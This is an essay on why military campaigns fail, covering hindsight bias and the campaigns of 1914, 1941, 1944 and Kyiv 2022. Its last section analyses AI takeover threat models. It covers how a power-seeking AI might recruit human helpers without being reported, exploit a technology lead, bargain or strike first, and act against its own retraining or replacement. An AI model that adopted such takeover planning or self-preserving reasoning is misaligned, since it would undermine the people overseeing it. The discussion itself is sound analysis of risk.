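The failures of 1914, 1941 and 1944 all involved breakdowns in timing, supply or communication, but a list of failures cannot show that such breakdowns decide campaigns. Suppose that 80 out of 100 campaigns suffer a serious breakdown and 40 of those fail, while 10 of the 20 that run smoothly also fail. Somebody who studied only the 50 failures would find a breakdown in 80% of them and might call breakdowns the main cause, even though half of the campaigns in each group failed.

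The invented numbers overstate the point, since a lost message or an empty fuel tank surely does some harm. To find out how much, historians would have to count the breakdowns in both winning and losing campaigns. Adding 1940 and Normandy helps a little, because they show that an army can win after serious breakdowns. They don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen as campaigns that went wrong and still succeeded.

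Commanders also cancel plans that look too weak, as the Allies did with many airborne operations in the summer of 1944, so historians cannot count the failures they avoided. Outcomes then affect how writers describe the campaigns that went ahead. Some historians call Kluck disobedient for crossing the Marne in 1914 against part of his orders, while writers usually praise Guderian's initiative in evading his orders to halt in 1940. If a French army had cut Guderian off on 17 May, his corps would be a standard example of a general advancing too far.

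In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle found that having more people, wealth or soldiers predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. He thinks the way armies use their forces explains more, particularly whether they use the "modern system", a set of methods that armies learned in the First World War. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and defenders spread their positions over a deep area and hold back reserves. Biddle tested the idea with statistics, computer simulations and close studies of three battles.

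One of the three was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British sent three armoured divisions against the Germans east of Caen after a heavy bombardment. The British had far more tanks and aircraft, but they lost several hundred tanks and did not break through, because the German defences were deep and had reserves behind them. The Germans had kept enough slack to repair a broken front, which Gamelin had not done in 1940.

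Biddle's work covers successes as well as failures, and it is good evidence that resources alone do not decide battles. It cannot settle whether planning matters more than execution, because his measure combines the two. For example, a general decides beforehand how deep to place his reserves, but his troops must know how to use them. Resources also still matter, since the British could replace the several hundred tanks they lost at Goodwood, while the Germans could not replace theirs.

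## How can a flawed plan be told from a failure to carry it out?

Biddle could compare many battles, but anyone judging a single campaign has only one result from which to decide how much to blame the plan. It helps to ask whether the planners could have known the fact that ruined the plan, whether the plan would usually have worked over many attempts with ordinary friction, and whether it left room for the setbacks the planners expected. All three questions concern the situation before the fighting, but the people answering them nearly always know how it ended.

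### What knowing the result does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described a small, brave Gurkha force in difficult mountains and British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group did not learn the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that said a different one of these outcomes had happened.

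| What the students read about the result | Estimated chance of British victory | Estimated chance of Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won (true) | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won (false) | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Fischhoff used four such passages. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who read no outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of the officers' slowly learned caution at 5.78 if they thought the British had won, and at 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

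He then told other students the result, but asked some to answer as they would have without knowing it, and others to answer as they thought students who did not know it had. The increases were still 9.2 and 8.7 points, respectively. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as more predictable than it was.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the result and those who did not. The effect may therefore be weaker or less dependable than Fischhoff's figures suggest, at least for short passages about unfamiliar events.

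People who know the odds a planner faced can still judge the decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things both times. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the students rated the successful one higher in 44% and the failed one higher in 9%. They gave the same rating in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

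Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect, which psychologists call outcome bias, was larger than in the original study and appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. The evidence for it is therefore stronger than the evidence for Fischhoff's result.

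A bad result can be fair evidence against a plan. Baron and Hershey accept this when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If good plans work 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, a historian who starts with no idea which kind a general had should raise the chance that it was bad from 50% to 70% after one defeat. A historian who has read the plan, the intelligence reports and the supply tables has better evidence and should give the result less weight.

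### Could the planners have known?

Eugenia Kiesling (2010), a historian at West Point, doubts that it helps much to call a fact "knowable". In *Strategic Thinking*, she examined why the French were unready for the German march through Belgium in 1914, though they had good evidence that it might come. In 1911 General Victor Michel proposed spreading the army along the Belgian frontier and using reserve regiments to fill the line. The war council rejected the idea unanimously, one general called Michel a "looney", and the war minister removed him. His successor, Joffre, had the same information about German capabilities and left most of that frontier open.

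Her second example is from 1938, when General Prételat commanded the French army that was to hold Sedan. He ran a map exercise in which German tanks came through the Ardennes and crossed the Meuse after 60 hours, within three hours of the time Guderian took two years later. Prételat then asked Paris for one more infantry division, some ammunition, medical units and a gas decontamination company.

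Kiesling argues that commanders consider only the enemy actions they could respond to. In her account, the French avoided thinking about the problem these warnings raised because they could not solve it. She adds that countries sometimes make bad choices because they have no better ones. If she is right, a historian who shows that the information was in the files has not shown that a better choice was available.

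Hindsight also makes false alarms easy to forget. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Before Market Garden, Allied intelligence officers correctly reported two SS panzer divisions in the Netherlands, but they also wrongly led the Americans to expect a mass of tanks in the Reichswald. Critics remember the first warning more often than the second. Judging whether planners should have acted on a warning requires knowing how many equally good warnings turned out to be wrong.

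The best evidence that a plan was flawed is a document, written beforehand, in which someone with the planners' information identified the problem. Examples are Schlieffen's remark that Germany was too weak to get round Paris and the German exercises in the winter of 1940–41 that ran into trouble with supply.

### Would it usually have worked?

A plan can be judged by how often it would fail if the same armies carried it out a hundred times, with the weather, accidents and mistakes of tired officers varying within the usual range. If it would fail 80 times, it was a poor plan even if the army also blundered. If it would fail 20 times, the actual failure was mostly bad luck or bad execution.

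Historians can only imagine these reruns, and the real course of events is the easiest to imagine, so it will tend to seem the most common. People can also disagree about what friction is ordinary. Montgomery's defenders may treat the fog of September 1944 as bad luck, while his critics treat it as normal for autumn. The earlier calculation for eight river crossings gave an 81% chance of success with time for one repair and 43% with none, so even the critics' judgment of the plan depends on how long they think Frost's men could have held out.

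War games come closest to rerunning a campaign, but they are built on the planners' assumptions, such as those about the Red Army in the German exercises before Barbarossa.

A plan that would usually fail can still be the best one available. If attacking gives a 35% chance of avoiding defeat and waiting gives 20%, a commander should attack, and a historian who looks only at the likely result will call him reckless.

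### Did it leave room for expected setbacks?

Judging plans by the planners' own words reduces the influence of hindsight. By this standard, the air staffs of Market Garden did well, because they feared heavy losses, prepared for them, and lost far fewer planes than they had feared. The planners of the ground advance did badly, because they recognised that losing one bridge could mean defeat and still relied on a single road and a tight timetable. The Barbarossa planners prepared well for the distance by including a three-week pause to refill the depots, but they prepared badly for a long war and had little to fall back on if it lasted into winter.

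This standard is too lenient on staffs that expect no trouble. A staff that foresees no setbacks passes easily without leaving room for any, while one that writes down its worries can fail. Anyone applying the standard therefore also has to ask what the staff could have known.

Judging a plan by how much slack it has can also be too harsh. Guderian crossed the Meuse at Sedan with almost none, but if he had waited for the rest of his guns, the French would have used those days to bring up reserves.

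### Failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt

Some historians think it is a mistake to blame a single planner or field commander. Eliot Cohen and John Gooch's *Military Misfortunes* (1990) traces defeats to organisations that failed to learn from past mistakes, anticipate future ones or adapt to changed circumstances. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Anatomy of the Long War’s Failings* (2009) applies these categories to a later war and describes anticipation as the armed services' peacetime effort to recognise important trends and the effects of new technology.

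| Kind of failure | Cohen and Gooch's case |
|---|---|
| To learn | American defence against submarines, 1942 |
| To anticipate | Israel's defence of the Suez front and the Golan Heights, 1973 |
| To adapt | The British at Gallipoli, August 1915 |
| To learn and to anticipate | The U.S. Eighth Army in Korea, late 1950 |
| All three | The fall of France, 1940 |

Cohen and Gooch took part of their approach from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents in systems whose parts are so closely linked that a small fault in one spreads to others. They begin by deciding exactly what failed and which critical tasks people left undone. They then draw a grid of command levels against tasks, fill in what each level did about each task, and trace the path through the grid that best explains the disaster. For Pearl Harbor, they defined the failure as the lack of a stout defence, and the tasks as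 passing on warnings, setting the right level of alert and coordinating the forces. They concluded that poor coordination mattered most.

The same method would explain the gap at the Marne in 1914 without blaming any one person. Moltke had no reliable way to reach his armies, Kluck and Bülow disagreed about the aim and moved without telling each other, and Hentsch relayed only part of a conversation. If any one of the three levels had worked properly, the others might have had time to correct their mistakes.

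Robert Doughty, who headed the history department at West Point, objected in a 1990 review essay also called *Military Misfortunes* that the results depend on the first step, identifying the failure. Historians have offered many explanations of Pearl Harbor, and anyone who starts from a different failure will find a different path. He compared using the three categories to being a pathologist who may choose only poor health, accident or suicide as a cause of death. He thought the Korean case study praised the basic skills of the 1st Marine Division and mentioned only as an afterthought that the Marines were fresh, nearly at full strength and close to a port.

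Doughty is right that the grid does not determine where an analysis should start. But it does require a historian to state what each level did, which makes lazy explanations harder to give than a general verdict on the plan does. It also allows individuals to be blamed. Cohen and Gooch held the organisation responsible for Gallipoli, though their own grid led mainly to the senior commanders. These two explanations can be reconciled if, as a study from the Australian Army Research Centre argues, weak command and staff work magnified the commanders' personal failings.

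The categories also overlap with the distinction between insight and execution. An army that failed to learn or anticipate has usually based its plan on a false belief, while a failure to adapt mostly shows up during the campaign, as a failure to recover. None of the three covers a commander who understood the danger and took the risk anyway.

### Why losers praise the plan

Kuhl, Halder and Montgomery each argued that a good plan had come close to succeeding and that somebody or something else had spoiled it. Hindsight bias should instead make defeated generals think they were bound to lose. All three most likely argued this way because they had their own reputations, or their staff's, to defend.

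The argument is also hard to refute. An army never carries out a plan exactly as written, so nobody can point to a case where the plan failed despite perfect execution. Every campaign includes some mistake, such as a late order or a missed turning, that a memoirist can blame.

Generals on the winning side also blamed poor execution for their lost battles. According to Kiesling, Joffre maintained after the French defeats of August 1914 that he had chosen the right place to strike and brought superior numbers there. He blamed the troops and commanders who had not mastered the new offensive methods.

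Such accounts may still be partly true. Other diaries support Halder's story of his quarrel with Hitler over Moscow. Documents written before the outcome was known are a better guide than memoirs. Later histories also need some caution, because hindsight bias occurs in written work such as Wikipedia articles as well as in individual judgement (Meuer, 2022).

### Russia's attempt to take Kyiv, 2022

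On 24 February 2022 Russian forces crossed into Ukraine from several sides, and one group drove from Belarus towards Kyiv. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, on the edge of the capital, to secure the runway for planes carrying reinforcements. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and shelled the runway, and the planes never landed. Russian ground forces took the airport the next day but could not get into the city. By early April they had left the Kyiv region.

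That November, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and two colleagues. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general and the study relies on data from Ukraine's General Staff, so it shows the campaign mainly from the Ukrainian side. It concludes that Russia meant to complete the invasion in ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. Russian deception kept much of the Ukrainian army away from Kyiv, so the attackers north of the city outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one.

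Secrecy made the deception work but also left the army unprepared. According to the study, some senior officers in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days ahead, and combat units received their orders only hours ahead. They had little time to study routes, arrange fuel or agree with neighbouring units on what to do if the enemy fought. Long columns jammed the roads north of the city, and vehicles ran out of fuel. The planners' choice of secrecy helped to cause these problems, which would look like a failure of supply and coordination to anyone who saw only the stranded vehicles.

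The planners' main false belief was that Ukraine would hardly resist. They could have known better, since Ukrainians had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas for eight years. But many Western officials and analysts also expected Kyiv to fall within days. In a 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and the historian Phillips O'Brien argued that most Western experts had greatly overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainian one. The strength of Ukrainian resistance was therefore harder to foresee than it seems now, but Russia's planners could have checked the condition of their own units.

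It is hard to say how often the attack would have worked in reruns. The attackers outnumbered the defenders twelve to one near the capital, and a few intact runways might have changed a good deal, as might the Ukrainian government's departure if it had fled early. The lack of a fallback is easier to judge. A RUSI report calls it the plan's greatest deficiency, because the Russian positions grew steadily worse as Ukraine mobilised and commanders had no alternative prepared. The planners were counting on surprise and had good reason to expect that it might fail.

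### Sorting the failures of 1914, 1941 and 1944

In the table, "in kind" means that planners could expect that type of trouble without knowing when or where it would come. Some of the classifications are debatable, especially for supply in 1941.

| Campaign | What went wrong | Kind | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Too few troops to get round Paris | Insight, or a knowing gamble | Yes, Schlieffen had said so |
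| 1914 | Messages took up to a day to arrive | Communication | Yes, from the range of the radios and the length of the wire |
| 1914 | Kluck and Bülow pursued different aims and a gap opened | Coordination | In kind |
| 1941 | The Red Army had far larger reserves than expected | Insight | Partly, since the planners knew how little they knew |
| 1941 | Supply targets fitted only a short war | Insight, appearing as supply | Yes, from the winter exercises |
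| 1941 | Trains ran badly on captured lines | Supply and coordination | Partly, from published German articles |
| 1944 | Only one airlift a day | Timing | Yes, from the number of planes |
| 1944 | German units recovered quickly | Insight | Partly, from a captured document |
| 1944 | No early attack in strength on the Nijmegen bridge | Communication and coordination | In kind |
| 1944 | Fog delayed reinforcements | Timing | In kind |

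Every failure in the table was at least partly foreseeable. This supports the view, which follows from Bungay's account of friction, that a plan with no allowance for friction is a failure of insight. If so, many of the failures of timing and communication in the table resulted from a false belief about war, and armies blame their drivers and signallers for their planners' mistakes.

Fischhoff argues that when information is limited, some surprises and failures are inevitable, and that it is unfair to condemn the people caught out by them without doing anything to improve the system they worked in. If he is right, a planner shouldn't be blamed for failing to foresee a particular surprise, but can still be blamed for not preparing for surprises at all.

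The best objection is that a planner can understand friction and still leave no slack, because leaving slack means giving something else up. Suppose an attack this week has a 40% chance of success. In two weeks the attacker would have more aircraft and a second road, but the enemy would have dug in, and the chance would be 30%. The general who attacks now will probably fail, and his plan will look careless, even though he made no false assumption and chose the better of two poor options.

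This objection is strong, and it defends part of Market Garden. Montgomery brought the date forward because the Germans were recovering, and a slower, safer operation might have met a stronger enemy. But the objection defends only the risks that brought some advantage. A second flight on the first day would have meant tired crews and neglected maintenance, but it would not have postponed the attack. The objection may also defend the younger Moltke, who doubted his chances and feared that Germany's position would get worse. It is a much weaker defence of Halder, who kept his plan after the winter exercises because of a false belief about the Red Army.

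## Would an AI seeking power face the same obstacles?

The planners of 1914, 1941 and 1944 could have foreseen most of the problems they met, at least in general terms. Some writers on AI expect a system more capable than any human would foresee such problems and plan around them. Others think the problems come from the world, and above all from other people, so even a brilliant planner would run into them.

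### Depending on other people

Adam Elkus takes the second view in "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (*The New Atlantis*, 2023). He objects that in stories where an AI without a body gains power by getting people to act for it, only the humans meet friction. The AI depends completely on its helpers, yet it has no serious difficulty getting them to do what it wants.

Elkus argues that the greatest source of friction is other people, including those on one's own side. His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin relied on networks of agents to tell him how Ukrainians would react, but informants, spies and senior officers each told the person above them what he wanted to hear. As a result, Putin acted on false beliefs despite his dictatorial power and large secret services.

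Elkus also gives examples of people outwitting machines. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. People create fake users and clicks to make money online, so an AI that learned about human behaviour from this data would learn some things that are false. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health agencies and universities had far more information and expertise than any one person, but they failed to persuade much of the public to wear masks.

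He concedes that none of this rules out an AI takeover, but he objects that the stories take human selfishness and folly into account only where they help the AI.

A mask campaign is a weak comparison, because it needs most of the public to cooperate, while someone plotting to gain power may need only a few people. But anyone who hears of a plot can report it, a difficulty that a mask campaign doesn't have. Suppose a planner needs ten helpers and asks one person after another until it finds them. Of those it asks, 5% agree, 2% report the request and so end the plan, and the rest do nothing. The chance of finding one helper before somebody reports it is 5 in 7, or 71%. The chance of finding all ten is 3.5%. If the planner judged people so well that only 0.2% reported it, the chance of finding all ten would rise to 68%.

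Skill with people would therefore help a great deal, but about a third of such plans would still fail. Elkus and his opponents disagree about how far an AI could improve on human skill. His examples cannot settle that because they come from human planners and fairly simple software.

### A lead in technology

An AI might also overcome its opponents with better technology. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI project could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world even if AI improved gradually. He reasoned from historical cases, and in one comparison he imagined the Germany of 1939 facing the world of 1910.

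A commenter answered that the German war machine would soon have stopped. The Germany of 1939 relied on trade, including goods from the Soviet Union that the Russia of 1910 could not have provided. The factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have driven into western Europe and run out of fuel. The commenter credited this way of thinking to Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*. By 1914 guns and railways differed so much between countries that an army could no longer easily use what it captured.

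Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, but then acknowledged that the commenter might be right. He later added a note that the post's original argument had "made a big mistake", though he did not say in the note that the mistake concerned supply.

The commenter also cited Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite having weapons decades ahead of its opponents'. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, also treat the recent Afghan war, the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Ukraine as cases in which an outmatched power won or forced a stalemate. The commenter still thought a decisive advantage possible, but expected that several AI systems might each hold one at different times and not use it because they were unsure of it.

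The point about supply carries over to AI fairly well. A system years ahead of its rivals in software would still need chips from a few specialised factories, as well as electricity and repairs that people provide. If it designed a better chip, somebody would have to build a plant to make it. However, an AI on good terms with its suppliers could keep buying what it needs, whereas an army cut off from trade has to capture it.

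### Bostrom's argument from superior abilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A member of an online reading group summarised the reasoning on its page *Superintelligence 8*. Humans have only slightly better mental faculties than other species, but those faculties let them pass on knowledge and made them very successful, so much greater intelligence should bring extreme power.

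The same reader doubted the conclusion because the ability to store and communicate information, rather than general intelligence, may have set humans apart. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has also criticised Bostrom's explanation of human dominance. These doubts weaken the conclusion less than they might seem to, since software can store and copy information very well.

A bigger weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that people did not come to dominate them by carrying out a plan. People spent many thousands of years trying things and keeping what worked, in groups that learned from one another. The example suggests that a large population of capable AI systems could become very powerful in time, but it gives little evidence about whether one system's plan would work at the first attempt.

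Bostrom also describes abilities that would matter for gaining control. *Superintelligence 8* lists strategizing among them, meaning skill at reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that the AI would use this ability to develop "a robust plan". A robust plan still works when some of its steps fail, so Bostrom assumed that a good enough strategist would allow for friction.

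### A planner that expects trouble

It is reasonable, up to a point, to assume that an AI would plan better than people did in these three campaigns. Some of the worst planning happened because people had reasons to ignore what they knew. Halder did not confront Hitler with the results of the winter exercises, and Montgomery dismissed a warning from a rival headquarters. An AI would not have a general's career or pride to protect, though it might have other biases from its training. It could also check a plan against far more past cases than a staff could read.

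But slack uses up resources, so a planner cannot prepare for everything it can imagine. It can also leave slack only for trouble it has thought of, and it may misjudge how likely each kind is, as the Barbarossa staff misjudged the Soviet reserves.

Elkus ends his essay with a comic story about a machine that foresees friction. It simulates conquering humanity and finds that people would keep cheating and confusing it. It settles for taking over a social media company instead, but those simulations go just as badly. Elkus means to show that nobody escapes the trouble other people cause. Still, the machine plans better than most generals, because it drops a bad plan before anyone is hurt.

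If real AI systems planned like this, they would rarely make a hopeless attempt, and those they did make would have better odds than Market Garden had. The failures of 1914, 1941 and 1944 would then be a poor guide to how such attempts would go.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo also looked for historical cases in which a small force won despite severe setbacks. He chose the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

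| Commander | European force | Setbacks | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first | His own side sent a larger force to arrest him, and the Aztecs drove him out of their capital | Local allies, steel, horses and guns, smallpox |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 men at first | A rebellion wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and the Spaniards fought each other | Capture of the emperor, a civil war, an epidemic, local allies |
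| Afonso, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Some enemies had more cannon, and he had rivals and traitors on his own side | Better ships and armour, local allies |

Cortés recovered from his defeats mainly by finding more allies. He defeated the force that came to arrest him and recruited its survivors. After the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán, their capital, he joined the nearby city of Tlaxcala in a general uprising. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and took the city.

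Kokotajlo thinks that weapons alone cannot explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local men with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports along the African coast. He concludes that a modest lead over its opponents might be enough for an AI to take over, without godlike technology or the power to persuade anyone of anything. It might also advise one group of people in a conflict with another and end up in charge of both.

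Historians give more weight to things the Spaniards did not control. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook chapter, attributes the conquests to a combination of the conquerors' boldness, their guns and horses, and the divisions within both empires. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says smallpox helped Cortés take Tenochtitlán as much as military strategy did, because it killed thousands in the city and badly weakened the defending army.

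Cortés's allies mattered just as much. By Kokotajlo's figures, at most one in 80 soldiers in the final attack was Spanish, so one could equally say that the Aztecs' neighbours defeated them with Spanish help. The allies had their own reasons to fight, and some changed sides. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of an AI that wins through human supporters, but it means that Cortés succeeded because the people he needed already wanted much of what he wanted. The Spanish broke their treaties with their allies only after winning.

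In the comments under his post, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already seized the emperor and fled the capital, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease had no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso is a weaker case because he took ports rather than whole empires. The best evidence from conquests without epidemics is that a small force with good ships could hold important points on a trade route.

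Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases, arguing that three such conquests by people from one small region can hardly be luck. But expeditions from that region also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. An estimate of how often small forces win would have to include his expedition too.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and presents the cases as suggestive, not as proof. They do show that an attacker can recover from disasters worse than anything the Allies suffered at Arnhem, but it is less clear whether an AI could do the same. If the conquerors' advantage was experience, an AI would lack it, since no AI has taken over the world before. Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might substitute for experience. Clausewitz thought only experience reduced friction, and Elkus would agree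 with him.

### Human limits and the limits of the world

Some of the failures in the three campaigns came from human limits such as fatigue, pride and misunderstanding, many of which an AI might avoid. Others came from distance, weather, materials or an enemy's secrets, which would hinder any planner.

| Kind of failure | Causes in human limits | Causes in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | Planners who dismissed warnings | Reserves the enemy had hidden or not yet raised |
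| Timing | Air crews who needed rest | Fog, rivers, the hours it takes to build a bridge |
| Supply | Railway offices that worked against each other | Fuel, spare parts and distance |
| Communication | Slow encoding, boastful reports | The range of a radio, the length of the wire |
| Coordination | Generals with different aims | One road for 20,000 vehicles |

**Insight.** A better planner would draw more from the same evidence, but some facts are not in the evidence. People hide their intentions, lie in surveys, and often don't know what they will do until they have to decide. Nobody in August 1914 could have discovered Joffre's decision to counterattack in September, because he had not made it yet. Goldstein, in a paper on war between AI and humanity, cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of working out what others believe. Those tests have right answers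 that the examiner knows, and they are easier than guessing which of two frightened officials will keep a secret.

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a plan that consists of thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them for decisions and messages and 80 for building, moving and testing things. If an AI did the first part a thousand times faster, the project would still take about 80 days. Critics of AI takeover stories make the same point with real projects such as the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production. Much of that time went on building, testing and correcting. Better designs could reduce the number of tests, and robots could speed up the work, but an AI would need to get the robots built first.

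An AI needs no fodder, and copying a program to a distant computer takes minutes. Armies weaken as they move away from home, which political scientists call the "loss of strength gradient." In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI systems. If he is right, Clausewitz's culminating point would apply to them only loosely, because spreading out would not exhaust them as it did the German army.

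AIs would still depend on a physical base. Data centres need a constant supply of electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and an AI cannot collect chips from the countryside as the Prussian army collected food in 1870. It is more like an army of 1914, which depended on railways for its shells. Goldstein also points out that data centres may be in cities, which would make it hard for people to attack them without killing other people. But being in a city also keeps the machines within reach of the people who maintain them.

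Machines seem to have their largest advantage in communication. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that digital minds would have components ten million times faster than the brain's. Copies of one system could exchange whole documents in the time Moltke's clerks needed to encode a line. They would also probably read an ambiguous phrase the same way, unlike Gavin and Lindquist at Nijmegen. Their interests might also differ less, and according to Bungay, differing interests distort messages between people.

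Copies of an AI would avoid quarrels like the one between Kluck and Bülow, but they could all miss the same flaw in a plan because they would lack colleagues who see things differently. If five officers each have an independent 80% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 99.97%. For five copies that think in exactly the same way, the chance is 80%.

Copies of the same AI would cooperate smoothly only if they wanted the same outcome for the world, whichever of them brought it about. If each copy wanted its own task to succeed, two copies could compete as hard as two generals. AI systems from different developers would have even less in common. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty because nobody wants to go first. He suggests that people could make AI systems less likely to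 unite against them by building many kinds that think in very different ways.

The road to Arnhem would have been just as narrow even with perfect agreement. An AI directing the Guards Armoured Division would probably have learned sooner that the Son bridge was down, but its engineers would still have needed the night to replace it.

### Why states fight, and why an AI might not

All three campaigns were open wars between states of roughly comparable power, in which the attacker had to win quickly. An AI seeking power might differ on each of these points.

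Goldstein starts by noting that most conflicts never become wars. He uses the bargaining model, a standard theory in political science. Suppose people and AI systems dispute control of resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, fighting is worth 40 to each. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

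The bargain breaks down if the sides disagree about their chances of winning. If people put their chance at 70%, they will want at least 56. If the AI systems put their own at 60%, they will want at least 48. Together they want 104, but there is only 100 to divide. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests measure AI abilities poorly, people cannot easily see how AI systems reach decisions, and the two sides have no earlier wars to judge by.

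In the model, friction makes fighting more destructive. If both sides expected a war to destroy 40 of the 100, fighting with even odds would be worth only 30 to each, leaving more room for a deal. An AI that took Clausewitz seriously would therefore have an extra reason to bargain. But commanders who expect an easy victory, as Halder did in 1941, leave friction out of their calculations, and an overconfident AI could do the same.

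Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that his model doesn't apply to parties as unequal as people and the ants whose hills they step on, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. The analysis therefore leaves out the case that worries Bostrom most, an AI far more powerful than people.

### Who would be in a hurry?

In each of the three campaigns, the attacker hurried, and did without much slack, because time seemed to be helping the enemy.

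An AI that expected to improve could gain by waiting. It could leave more slack in its plans, act when conditions suited it, and avoid a fight altogether if its position kept getting stronger. The German experience would then be a better guide to the behaviour of its human opponents, because their advantage would be shrinking.

Goldstein argues that an expected shift in power toward AI systems could give people a reason to fight early. In an invented example, the two sides have 100 to divide each year for ten years. A war would permanently cut that to 80 a year, all of which would go to the winner. People have a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 48 a year to them, or 480 in all. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year. After that, the AI systems will not accept less than 64 a year, since they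 could expect that much from fighting. This leaves people at most 36 a year, for a ten-year total of 424. People do better by fighting at once, though both sides would gain if the AI systems could make a believable promise to stay generous.

An AI that understood this might expect an early attack and strike first. Goldstein mentions that some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 for a similar reason, to stop Russia from becoming too strong. The AI could therefore have less freedom to wait than it seems. It might also expect its developer to replace or retrain it, or a rival AI to overtake it. Any of these would give it a deadline, and it would then face the same choice between speed and slack as the generals did.

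### Power that people hand over

An AI might not need a campaign at all. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will give AI systems control of the economy and infrastructure willingly, because it pays. (The institute wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and the essay belongs to a series whose authors speak for themselves.)

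The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI trading systems. One employs a team to check and understand each recommendation. The other follows the recommendations blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more. The same pressure would act on hospitals, power grids and armies. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with an AI system and only 100 without it, removing the system means letting 100 more patients die each week. Each new system would be harder to give up than the last, and people would have connected the most capable and most dangerous system to the most things.

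According to the essay, people probably could not agree to switch such a system off in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the U.S. government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. Shutting down AI would cause far greater losses and would require rival governments to believe in the same threat.

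The argument about adoption is persuasive where a system is reliable and its mistakes do little harm. Where one bad decision can ruin a firm or kill a patient, checking is worth more than speed, and a firm that lets a system trade unchecked may fail before it can outcompete its rivals. The argument about shutdown is less convincing. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks, at enormous cost and with poor information about the virus. But people were already dying in large numbers, and a warning about what an AI system might do later would give governments less to act on.

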